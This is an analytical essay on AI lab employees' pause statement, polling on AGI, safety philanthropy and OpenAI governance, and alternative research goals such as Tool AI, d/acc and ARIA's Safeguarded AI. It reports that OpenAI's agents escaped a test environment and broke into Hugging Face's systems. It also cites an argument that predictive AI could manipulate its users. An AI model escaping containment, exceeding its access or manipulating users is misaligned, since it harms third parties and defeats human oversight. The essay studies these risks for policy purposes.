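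The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, noted that the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence was on the list. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, counted 1,224 names the next day and reproduced a rough estimate of how many employees had signed at each company.

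| Company | Signatories | Share of employees listed on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

These shares are weak evidence of the views of the other employees, who may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the statement. Many of them do work unrelated to training models. Senior researchers were more likely to sign than the average employee, partly because the organisers seem to have focused on them.

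In the statement, the employees said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing that work. They did not ask any company to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

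OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI helped shape its language, so the statement differs somewhat from the Project Maven protest, in which Google's staff pressed a reluctant employer. Endorsing it required little of the companies, which could keep training at full speed until governments had built the tools, agreed on rules and decided to use them.

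The companies have a serious reason for waiting. If one slows down alone, a less cautious competitor may take the lead, leaving the world no safer. An agreement covering everyone would solve this, but only if each company could check that the others were keeping to it, for example by monitoring large training runs. So the request for tools makes sense even for someone who wants to slow down immediately.

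Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the statement understated the danger. He objected that it opened by promising a "dramatically better future", which he thought engineers would never do for a bridge that might collapse. Thezvi replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. By contrast, the Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* calls "pacing" vague because it could cover many policies, and warns that slowing AI could delay cures and economic growth.

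### Have voters or customers changed what companies build?

The most obvious way for the public to change companies' goals is through law, but by autumn 2026 Congress had done little, and the House was in recess until November. The White House accord of September was voluntary, and Trump opposed slowing down because he feared China would benefit. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. Yet his opponents had little to gain, since 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither.

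The government did restrict some models that summer. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. Officials were reacting to what the models could do, and their orders affected who could use the models without changing what the companies were trying to build next.

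Opposition to data centres has had more effect on politics. About two-thirds of Americans oppose new ones, and even more oppose them in their own communities. The issue became prominent in the midterm campaigns, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a moratorium. If such a bill passed, companies would have less compute than they planned, which could delay AGI.

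Local opposition to data centres might not change AI companies' aims. Suppose a company expects 100 units of compute and plans to use 60 for customers and 40 for training new models. If local opposition reduces that by 20 units, the company could protect its income by cutting training in half, or protect its research by turning customers away. Voters would have reduced the company's compute, but the company would still decide what to give up. Many neighbours also object to the noise, so a quieter data centre that trained the same model might satisfy them.

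Customers don't seem to be pushing companies away from AGI. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. In the FLI survey, 46 per cent used AI tools at least once a week. A person can reasonably use a chatbot at work and still want the government to restrict its successors. AI companies also sell to businesses, and those purchases are weak evidence of what voters think of superintelligence.

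Public disapproval could also make it harder for companies to hire. An Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September 2026 because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity, but one resignation is not evidence of a staff shortage. Better evidence would be a rise in candidates turning down job offers and citing the company's goal. Salvaggio argues that people who think AGI is impossible or undesirable are unlikely to train for such work. If he is right, companies can keep recruiting people who believe in AGI even as it becomes less popular.

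### Why OpenAI paused training

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, nine months after 64 per cent of respondents in the FLI poll had supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. But Altman said a security breach in July had forced the pause, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

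The breach is enough to explain OpenAI's pause. Hugging Face had reported the breach to the police, and a company that has lost control of its own software has good reason to stop and find out why. Public opinion may still have made OpenAI react more strongly. Showing this would require internal records that mention public reaction, or a pause that followed an election or a protest without any security incident. The 2026 pauses followed security incidents, so they are weak evidence that public opinion had any effect.

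Anthropic's call in June for a coordinated way to pause also had a technical explanation. The company had disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors. By the end of July, both companies were saying that the world might need to slow down, but neither had given up AGI as a goal.

The companies may also have influenced the public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Some of the 55 per cent who favoured slowing down may have taken the idea from Altman or Amodei. That can't explain the FLI results from 2025, but it makes the later polls weaker evidence of pressure on the companies.

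### Do people have a settled view of AGI?

Critics of these polls can argue that most people have no settled opinion about AGI, so their answers depend on how the pollster describes it. In 2025, an Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly divided over whether AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, while a Pew survey found 50 per cent concerned about AI and only 10 per cent excited. The blogger secondraven repeated one of the two polls in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* and concluded that the answers depend on what people take "AI" to mean. Polls about AGI should be even more vulnerable to this problem, because most people know AGI only from a description.

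In the FLI survey, 52 per cent of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, but at least as many of them supported each of three kinds of regulation. Since unrestricted development and heavy regulation both had majority support, some of these respondents must have supported both. The sample probably included few such workers, but if people in the field give contradictory answers, others probably do too.

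Defenders of the polls can reply that people don't need a detailed view of AGI to want caution. A patient who can't explain how a drug works may still want it tested before anyone sells it, and about 73 per cent of respondents in the FLI poll wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals. Other sponsors, including AP-NORC and Reuters/Ipsos, which had no campaign to promote, asked different questions in 2026 and also found wariness. Supporters of the superintelligence statement might add that companies don't have the public's consent if people are still undecided.

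The reply is convincing for a general preference for caution and outside oversight, but less so for a prohibition on superintelligence, where the evidence comes largely from one poll by the campaign's sponsor. Opinion could also change quickly. Analysts at The Argument, a magazine that polls voters, think people will see AI's dangers as theoretical until they feel them in their own lives, and one worries that this will take a crisis. A cure for a common cancer might move opinion just as fast in the other direction.

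People might form steadier views if they heard evidence in organised public deliberations before answering. It would be especially useful to learn what proof of safety would satisfy the 34 per cent who are willing to wait for it, because a prohibition has majority support only while they remain unconvinced.

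## Donors who fund AI safety

A few wealthy donors worried about AGI long before pollsters asked the public about it. They paid for research into making AI safe, and some also gave money to developers, hoping to change their goals. The largest early grant of this kind was $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI in March 2017. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, was funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

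### A seat on OpenAI's board

When OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in unrestricted funding, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the case for the grant depended much more on this partnership than on the work the money would pay for.

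Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a leading laboratory that was trying to build "transformative AI", its term for AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were clearly such laboratories. It expected that, if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. In October 2017 it gave one of those groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an eighth as much as it had given OpenAI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

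Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that OpenAI mainly wanted the endorsement of a safety-minded funder, since it hardly needed the money. The grant was only 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's first donors had pledged. But OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so Open Philanthropy may have supplied about a fifth of the donations it actually received.

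Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to press for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. He already knew some of the staff well. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers there, were advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. These ties make the effect of the board seat harder to isolate, because Karnofsky could have argued for safety at home without it.

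By early 2018 Karnofsky was one of OpenAI's four directors. OpenAI said then that it would soon set out its principles, and it published its Charter that spring. The Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival fits the job he had taken on, though it is not clear who proposed the promise. He was still a director in 2019 when OpenAI created its for-profit arm, so he either accepted the change or could not prevent it.

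OpenAI began to retreat from openness before it received Open Philanthropy's grant, so the grant can't fully explain the change. Open Philanthropy had doubted OpenAI's early plan to distribute AI widely, but when it announced the grant in 2017, it noted that OpenAI's recent publications already fitted the more cautious view. In 2018, OpenAI dropped the sentence about openness from its tax filing.

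Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic, and later went to work there. Helen Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board in 2021 and was among the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. Altman's quick return suggests that even a majority of directors had limited power over a company whose staff and investors backed its chief executive.

In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who seems to have had inside knowledge of the arrangement wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but cautioned that a single director's influence is hard to establish.

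### Early investors in DeepMind and Anthropic

Other people worried about AI bought shares in the companies building it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Musk both invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. Musk said he invested more to monitor the technology than to earn a return, and Tallinn has said he hoped to influence safety. The sale ended any influence they had as shareholders.

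Tallinn also led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to AI safety, led a round of $580 million. Anthropic's founders already cared about safety and had left OpenAI partly over it, so these investors may have mattered more by helping to start the company than by persuading its founders. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion in one round, about 240 times as much as in its first, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*. Safety-minded investors now supply very little of its capital.

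### How donors built a research field

Most safety donors funded work outside the big developers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that much of its AI funding was meant to build "a general field and culture" that could respond to many possible futures, more than to support any particular line of research.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the culture that resulted. By "epistemic culture" they mean a community's shared ways of deciding what it knows. They trace this one to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar), to the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and to the idea of AI safety itself. They describe four ways in which the community developed and spread these ideas:

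- career advice and web forums
- forecasts about AI
- research papers
- prize competitions

A forecast that AGI is close makes safety work look urgent, and a career adviser can point students towards it before they specialise in something else. A donor who offers a prize chooses the problem and pays only for good answers.

Open Philanthropy also began funding fellowships for doctoral students in 2018, and in early 2025 it published a funding call for technical safety research with about $40 million to spend. Fellowships were probably a cheaper way to bring people into the field than recruiting established scientists, since Myers found that it costs a lot to move them to a new topic.

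Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth and did not examine parallel ones, such as researchers working on the present-day harms of AI, so their study can't show whether forums and prizes made AI safety unusual. According to the abstract for a talk by Ahmed at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, members of the community now work in companies, universities and policy organisations.

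Developers now rely on some of the groups that donors built. Coefficient Giving helped start Redwood Research and still funds it, as Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside groups examine its models during training and internal use. One of them, METR, began inside a nonprofit that Christiano founded.

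The groups can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI decides what they see. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. Donors have thus paid for better checks on AGI development, but these checks don't change its goal.

### How much money there is

Nobody seems to keep a reliable total for AI safety funding. Longterm Wiki puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $336 million since 2014, including about $50 million in 2024, and estimates that this is about 60 per cent of the field's external funding. That would make the total roughly $560 million. These figures are rough, as the wiki rates its own page on Coefficient Giving 55 out of 100 for quality.

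Coefficient Giving's overall budget is much larger. It directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health, according to Berger (2026) in *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Governments now pay for alignment research too. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million. The project makes grants of up to £1 million, according to Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised the project another $7.5 million in February 2026. A public fund for independent research therefore gets part of its money from a developer.

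The OpenAI Foundation could dwarf all of these funders. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making the foundation the largest US charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away only about $41 million in 2025. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

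Most of the OpenAI Foundation's announced grants are for work other than AI safety. They include $100 million for Alzheimer's research and $250 million for work on AI's economic effects, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, and $50 million for community groups, according to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The Foundation funds safety research through its AI Resilience programme. In June, the programme's head, Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. An equal split among these four areas would give model safety about $33 million.

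| Funding or spending | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, 2024 | About $50 million | The whole field |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | One research group |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, 2026 | $7.5 million | Independent alignment research |
| OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience grants, June 2026 | Over $130 million | Four areas, including model safety |
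| OpenAI's expected cash burn, 2026 | $45 billion | Everything it spends beyond its income |

The last figure comes from CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. That rate is about $123 million a day, so the Foundation's $130 million would cover about 25 hours. The comparison is crude because much of OpenAI's spending goes on serving customers, and the table leaves out the safety research that developers do themselves. But OpenAI is only one company, and better accounting is unlikely to close a gap of this size.

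Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if OpenAI and Anthropic complete their share offerings. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on how highly investors value those companies. A donor whose fortune is in Anthropic shares might still pay for harsh criticism of Anthropic, but a successful campaign to slow AI down would leave that donor with less to give.

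### Did donors help to start the race?

Critics argue that safety donors sped up the development of the AI they feared. Open Philanthropy's early support gave OpenAI money and a reputation for caution, which may have helped it recruit. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz then helped to launch Anthropic, whose coding agent later pushed OpenAI to improve its own.

Some safety research also had commercial uses. At OpenAI, Christiano did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Researchers wanted models that would do what people intended, and the method helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for.

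Defenders reply that OpenAI existed for more than a year before the grant. An account in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* describes Altman as happy to have Open Philanthropy join but unconcerned if it declined. This is a good answer to the claim that the grant created OpenAI, but a weaker one to the claim that the grant helped OpenAI grow, because apparently little of the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI arrived. However, Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was more than 30 times the size of the grant, so the grant probably made little difference to OpenAI's speed after that.

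Anthropic is a harder case for the defenders, because its early investors helped create a strong new competitor. Karnofsky accepted in a later interview that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare, but he thought there were other considerations too. A careful developer might also improve its rivals' behaviour. After Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI has partly followed through. It is hard to say whether such gains outweigh the extra competition.

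### Did a few donors narrow the field?

Another complaint is that donors who feared catastrophe led the whole field to study it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work to stop a hiring program from discriminating. They find that researchers and organisations in the field tend instead to talk about catastrophic risks from future systems.

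Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. If one funder does supply 60 per cent of the money, a young researcher has good reason to choose problems that funder cares about.

The donors' best reply is that hardly anyone else would pay for this work. Money for a neglected risk can add research without reducing research on other subjects. Some researchers were studying existential risk before the large grants began, so donors may have chosen people who already agreed with them. The complaint would be stronger if donors had drawn people away from work on bias or privacy. Asking applicants for safety fellowships what they would otherwise have studied would help show whether this happened.

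The pool of donors is also widening. Tuna told Stanford PACS that donors other than her and Moskovitz gave more than $200 million of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. More donors won't necessarily bring more points of view, because the same people advise several of them. Taylor says in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient Giving. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy, to its board and safety committee. He can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's governance, counts him as one of only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who do not also sit on the company's board.

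### What developers would have done without the donors

DeepMind's and OpenAI's founders wanted to build AGI before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI any money, and neither laboratory has given up the goal since, so donors can't explain it. Donors could have affected how many people worked on safety, what the boards paid attention to, and whether competent outsiders were available when something went wrong. Redwood depends on donors, so its investigation is fairly good evidence that they helped make such outsiders available.

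Anthropic might not exist in its present form without its early investors. But its founders had already built leading models at OpenAI, so ordinary venture capitalists might well have backed them on different terms.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether its partnership with OpenAI had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities", and to review the question in depth after three years. It does not appear to have published that review, which could have been the most direct evidence of what the grant changed.

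The collapse of FTX in November 2022 offers a rough test of how funding affects the wider field. Bankman-Fried's foundation had promised grants to AI safety researchers, and it stopped paying for reasons that had nothing to do with their work. Someone could still trace those researchers to see who stayed in the field, who joined an AI company and who changed subject. Other donors later funded some of them, which would make the result harder to interpret.

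## Proposals for choosing the goals of AI research

Most AI safety donors assumed that somebody would try to build AGI and paid to make the attempt safer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to the goal of building AGI. They argue that talk of AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals of any kind by worsening six obstacles, which they call "traps".

### Six obstacles to choosing a goal

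People who use the same word can easily assume that they agree about what it means, which the paper calls the illusion of consensus. At the White House in January 2025, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, told Trump to expect AGI within his term. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, wondered what listeners thought he meant. Son could have meant a machine that equals the median skilled adult or one that beats 99 per cent of skilled adults.

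Vague concepts also help researchers claim more than their experiments show, a problem the paper calls supercharging bad science. In a 2022 study, researchers presented a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to using the word without checking whether the model does anything like what people do when they imagine. They add that many AI researchers explore until they find something interesting, then report the finding as if they had set out to test for it.

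Presuming value-neutrality means treating a choice about values as a technical matter. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite as examples Legg and Hutter's formula and psychologists who want a purely statistical definition of human intelligence because cultures define it differently.

In a goal lottery, a field adopts a goal that lacks merit because of luck or incentives. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be wrong, while the AI industry invested in expert systems.

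Researchers can build up "generality debt" when they make a flexible system and put off deciding what it is for. The term is a play on technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking shortcuts now. Machine-learning papers use "general" in at least eight senses, including doing many tasks, coping with unfamiliar data and accepting many kinds of input, and most do not define it. Putting off the decision causes problems at testing, because engineers can test a tool under its normal operating conditions, but a "universal algorithm" meant for any environment doesn't have any.

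The last obstacle is normalised exclusion, the habit of leaving other disciplines and affected people out of decisions about research. In 2015 journalists reported that image-recognition software had labelled Black people as gorillas, and companies still had not properly fixed the problem more than eight years later.

These problems are real, but none of them depends on AGI. The gorilla labels came from ordinary photo software, and Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that the scientific failings in the paper all exist independently of AGI. The paper's distinctive claim is that AGI makes them worse, but it supports this only with examples. A better test would compare papers that invoke AGI with papers on similar methods that don't, counting the undefined terms and the results other teams could not reproduce in each group.

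### Specific goals, many goals and more people

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. Researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals very specifically. Otherwise the developers who settle the details can pursue their own aims while everyone else believes the system does something different. The field should also pursue many goals, using many approaches, and spread its compute more evenly among them. Finally, users, people affected by the research, experts from other fields and the workers who label training data should all help choose the goals.

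These recommendations can conflict. When more people help choose a goal, it may have to be vaguer for all of them to accept it, as with the superintelligence statement. Having many goals reduces this pressure, since each group can pursue a specific aim without persuading the others. But compute is scarce, so somebody still has to divide it among the groups.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a single goal is sometimes necessary, for example to coordinate action on climate change. If AI researchers want one, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is hardly more specific than OpenAI's mission. They defend it by arguing that good methods already exist for checking whether a technology meets the needs of users or patients, but those methods can be applied only after someone has specified which users or patients.

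### The case for keeping AGI as the goal

The strongest opposing view is that AGI is a good goal that needs a better definition. Morris and colleagues point out that human-level intelligence has guided AI researchers since the Dartmouth workshop. A shared, measurable definition would help people compare models and help regulators write clear rules. Companies will probably pursue AGI whatever academics call it, so outsiders may be better off with a precise public standard than with none. One system that can learn new tasks might also help doctors, farmers and translators without a separate research programme for each.

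Their definition answers several of the complaints above. They want tests to use tasks that people value for any reason, including social and artistic ones, and to check whether a system can learn new skills and knows when to ask for help. They model their levels on the standard ones for self-driving cars, so that policymakers can attach particular risks to each stage. For example, they expect job losses to become a serious risk at the "Expert" level and the most extreme dangers to appear above it. They leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high, but below 100 per cent.

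*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later paper by Google DeepMind researchers, fills in part of this by dividing cognition into ten faculties, such as attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same private, independently audited tasks, then report a separate score for each faculty. A system at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 30th for learning would therefore not count as matching the typical person, even with a high average. The researchers acknowledge that good tests are still missing for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking).

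The comparison group has also changed, from adults with the relevant skill in 2023 to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education in the 2026 proposal. The new group is a reasonable standard for basic abilities such as memory, but far too easy for skilled work. If 5 adults in 100 can program, a system could beat 95 per cent of the sample and still be worse than every programmer. Better definitions can therefore still allow misleading claims about "human level".

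Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give three reasons for rejecting this programme. People often want AGI as a goal because it promises one large, unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The words "intelligence" and "general" carry so much cultural weight that they will encourage hype however carefully researchers define them. And people who pursue AGI tend to overlook the human needs that technology should serve.

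*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) audits definitions of AGI and finds that no fixed procedure governs how the DeepMind levels or their benchmarks would change. Benchmark selection, certification and revision all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote the framework, which is a serious weakness in a standard for judging that laboratory's products. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the comparison with humans, arguing that people are not truly general and that copying them is therefore too limited an aim for AI.

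In their reply, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue persuasively against AGI as the field's only goal, but much less persuasively against AGI as one goal among several. Someone who wants the field to pursue many goals has no obvious reason to exclude AGI. People could also hype whatever term replaced AGI, as the White House's use of "super intelligence" suggests. The paper also leaves open whether general systems will serve specific needs better than specialised ones. If a general model turned out to be the best tool for diagnosing disease, a researcher who cared only about patients might work on it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out versions of the AGI goal that avoid the traps they describe.

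### Capable tools without full autonomy

Aguirre proposes a more definite alternative, which he calls Tool AI. He describes full AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people, and he wants developers to stop short of that combination. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent but narrow. A system that answered expert questions on every subject without acting on its own would be intelligent and general but not autonomous. He would allow both, with much more care over the second.

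Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by waiting to build AGI. AlphaFold surpassed the best human scientists at its task with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer to find without AGI and calls this a real loss. But he argues that humanity could build AGI later, once it knew how to do it safely, whereas it might not recover from building it badly. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole but much weaker for someone who will die while waiting. It depends on how likely a disaster is and how much slower tools like AlphaFold would be, and Aguirre doesn't quantify this trade-off.

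It may also be hard to keep AI tools from becoming autonomous. Aguirre concedes that developers could probably make a very general and capable system autonomous fairly easily. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, with six levels from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. They argue that developers need not give a system the highest level its capabilities could support. They are right, but a company could raise the level in a later update if a competitor's agent was selling well.

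*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that even a system trained only to make accurate predictions could gain from making the world more predictable, or from manipulating its users into asking easier questions. Removing autonomy from the product would then not remove the incentive to do these things. Aguirre wants developers to guarantee limits on any autonomous behaviour by giving a probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Mathematical proof could supply that reason, but he acknowledges that it currently works only for fairly short programs and simple properties.

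### AI that complements workers

Economists' work on wages suggests another goal. Aguirre describes a model by Anton Korinek and his collaborators of what happens as AI takes over more of the tasks in each job. In the model, productivity and wages both rise at first. Past a certain point, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse, because employers can do without the worker.

For example, a surveyor's report might involve ten half-hour tasks, so she finishes one in five hours. If software does five of the tasks, she can finish two reports in that time, and if it does nine, she can finish ten. Her time becomes more valuable as long as customers want the extra reports. Once the software does the tenth task, nobody has to hire her, and she can charge little more than the software costs.

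A funder who accepted this could pay for AI that handles parts of jobs and makes people better at the rest. Mitchell once worked for a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help the user. She told Hendrix that enthusiasm for AGI sidelines the analysis such work needs. An obvious test of assistive technology is whether the user can do more than before.

The test is less clear for ordinary jobs. If customers want only as many reports as before, half the surveyors become unnecessary once the software can do five of the ten tasks. So whether an AI tool complements workers depends on demand as well as on its design, and a funder would have to track pay and employment to find out. A company that stopped at nine tasks would also leave the profitable tenth task to its competitors. Aguirre thinks that giving up AGI would preserve most of the productivity without the collapse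 in wages, but he still expects large job losses over several years.

### Protective technologies first

Another proposal is to speed up technologies that defend people before building more dangerous ones. Supporters call this "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". Aguirre would like the US government to replace any Manhattan Project for AGI with an Apollo programme for secure and controllable systems. The programme would include work on security features built into AI chips, proofs that an AI system has a working off-switch, and AI tools that rewrite software to make it harder to attack.

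A funder can support protective technology without AI companies' cooperation. A secure water system protects people even if every AI company ignores the funder, whereas the Tool AI strategy fails if one capable developer builds AGI anyway. But many protective tools have other uses, and some could help AI companies make their models more capable. A funder also can't make developers wait until protections are in place.

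### Putting a goal to the test

George Heilmeier, the DARPA director who demanded milestones from AI researchers in the 1970s, wrote a set of questions for judging research proposals. The agency still uses them to assess every proposed programme, according to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*. The table paraphrases the questions, and Airman Magazine's *AF Chief Scientist* gives the full wording.

The table applies them to Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the UK government. The answers come mainly from the plan that the programme's director, Ammann, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026).

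| Heilmeier's question | Answer for Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without jargon? | Use AI to produce mathematical proof that software and machines behave as intended |
| How do people do it today, and what limits them? | With proof tools designed for human users, which can't keep up with code written by AI |
| What is new, and why should it succeed? | AI agents do the hard work of finding a proof, and a small trusted program checks it |
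| Who cares, and what difference would it make? | Users such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials, with benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
| What are the risks? | The proof may rest on a bad specification, and institutions may fail to govern the new tools |
| How much will it cost? | More than the £18 million that ARIA moved into the proof tools |
| How long will it take? | From mid-2024 to the end of 2027 |
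| What are the mid-term and final exams? | One candidate is a firewall with a proof that it works |

The last answer is the weakest. Ammann expects other people to build the most important applications after the programme ends, so those applications can't serve as its final test. A verified firewall would show that the tools work on one problem, but not that society had become much safer.

The programme has revised its aims twice and explained both changes publicly. ARIA (2024) invited comments on the first version of the plan from February of that year. In response to concerns about whether the work would be useful, it asked for proposals on practical applications much earlier than planned.

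The second revision went further and cancelled a planned competition. ARIA had intended to pay a team to train specialised AI, to show that advanced AI could be useful in critical systems under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) is an interview about the cancellation with David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody, because he now expected companies' general models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and its chief executive agreed.

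ARIA moved the £18 million to proof tools. By May 2026 it had also given up on timely international agreement about gatekeepers and adopted a broader aim of making society more resilient. Because ARIA moved the funding, its operative goal changed as well as its stated one. The agency deserves credit for publishing its reasons and for stopping work it no longer expected to be useful.

However, a few officials made the decision in private, and the public learned of it afterwards. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late, which suggests nobody had agreed in advance when to stop. Teams that had prepared applications were probably among those harmed.

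### Rewriting "AGI that benefits all of humanity"

OpenAI's mission would do badly on Heilmeier's questions because it has no deadline and no test for success. A hypothetical version that somebody could check is to use AI software to help nurses at 100 rural clinics in Zambia start treating tuberculosis sooner.

| | "AGI that benefits all of humanity" | The rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | Everyone | People with tuberculosis who use the 100 clinics |
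| Measure | None | Median days from first visit to treatment, compared with 100 similar clinics without the software |
| Deadline | None | At least ten days faster by the end of 2029 |
| Decision-maker | Not named | A panel of health officials, nurses and former patients, on which the developer has no vote |
| Condition for stopping | None | Less than three days' gain by the end of 2028, or more mistaken treatment than in the other clinics |

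Suppose the median wait falls from 30 days to 16 in the clinics with the software, and from 30 to 24 in the other clinics because the health ministry has hired more nurses. The software then saved about eight days, not the 14 that the developer could advertise, and the project missed its ten-day target by two. OpenAI's mission, as worded, could never be shown to have been missed in this way, because no outcome would clearly count as failure.

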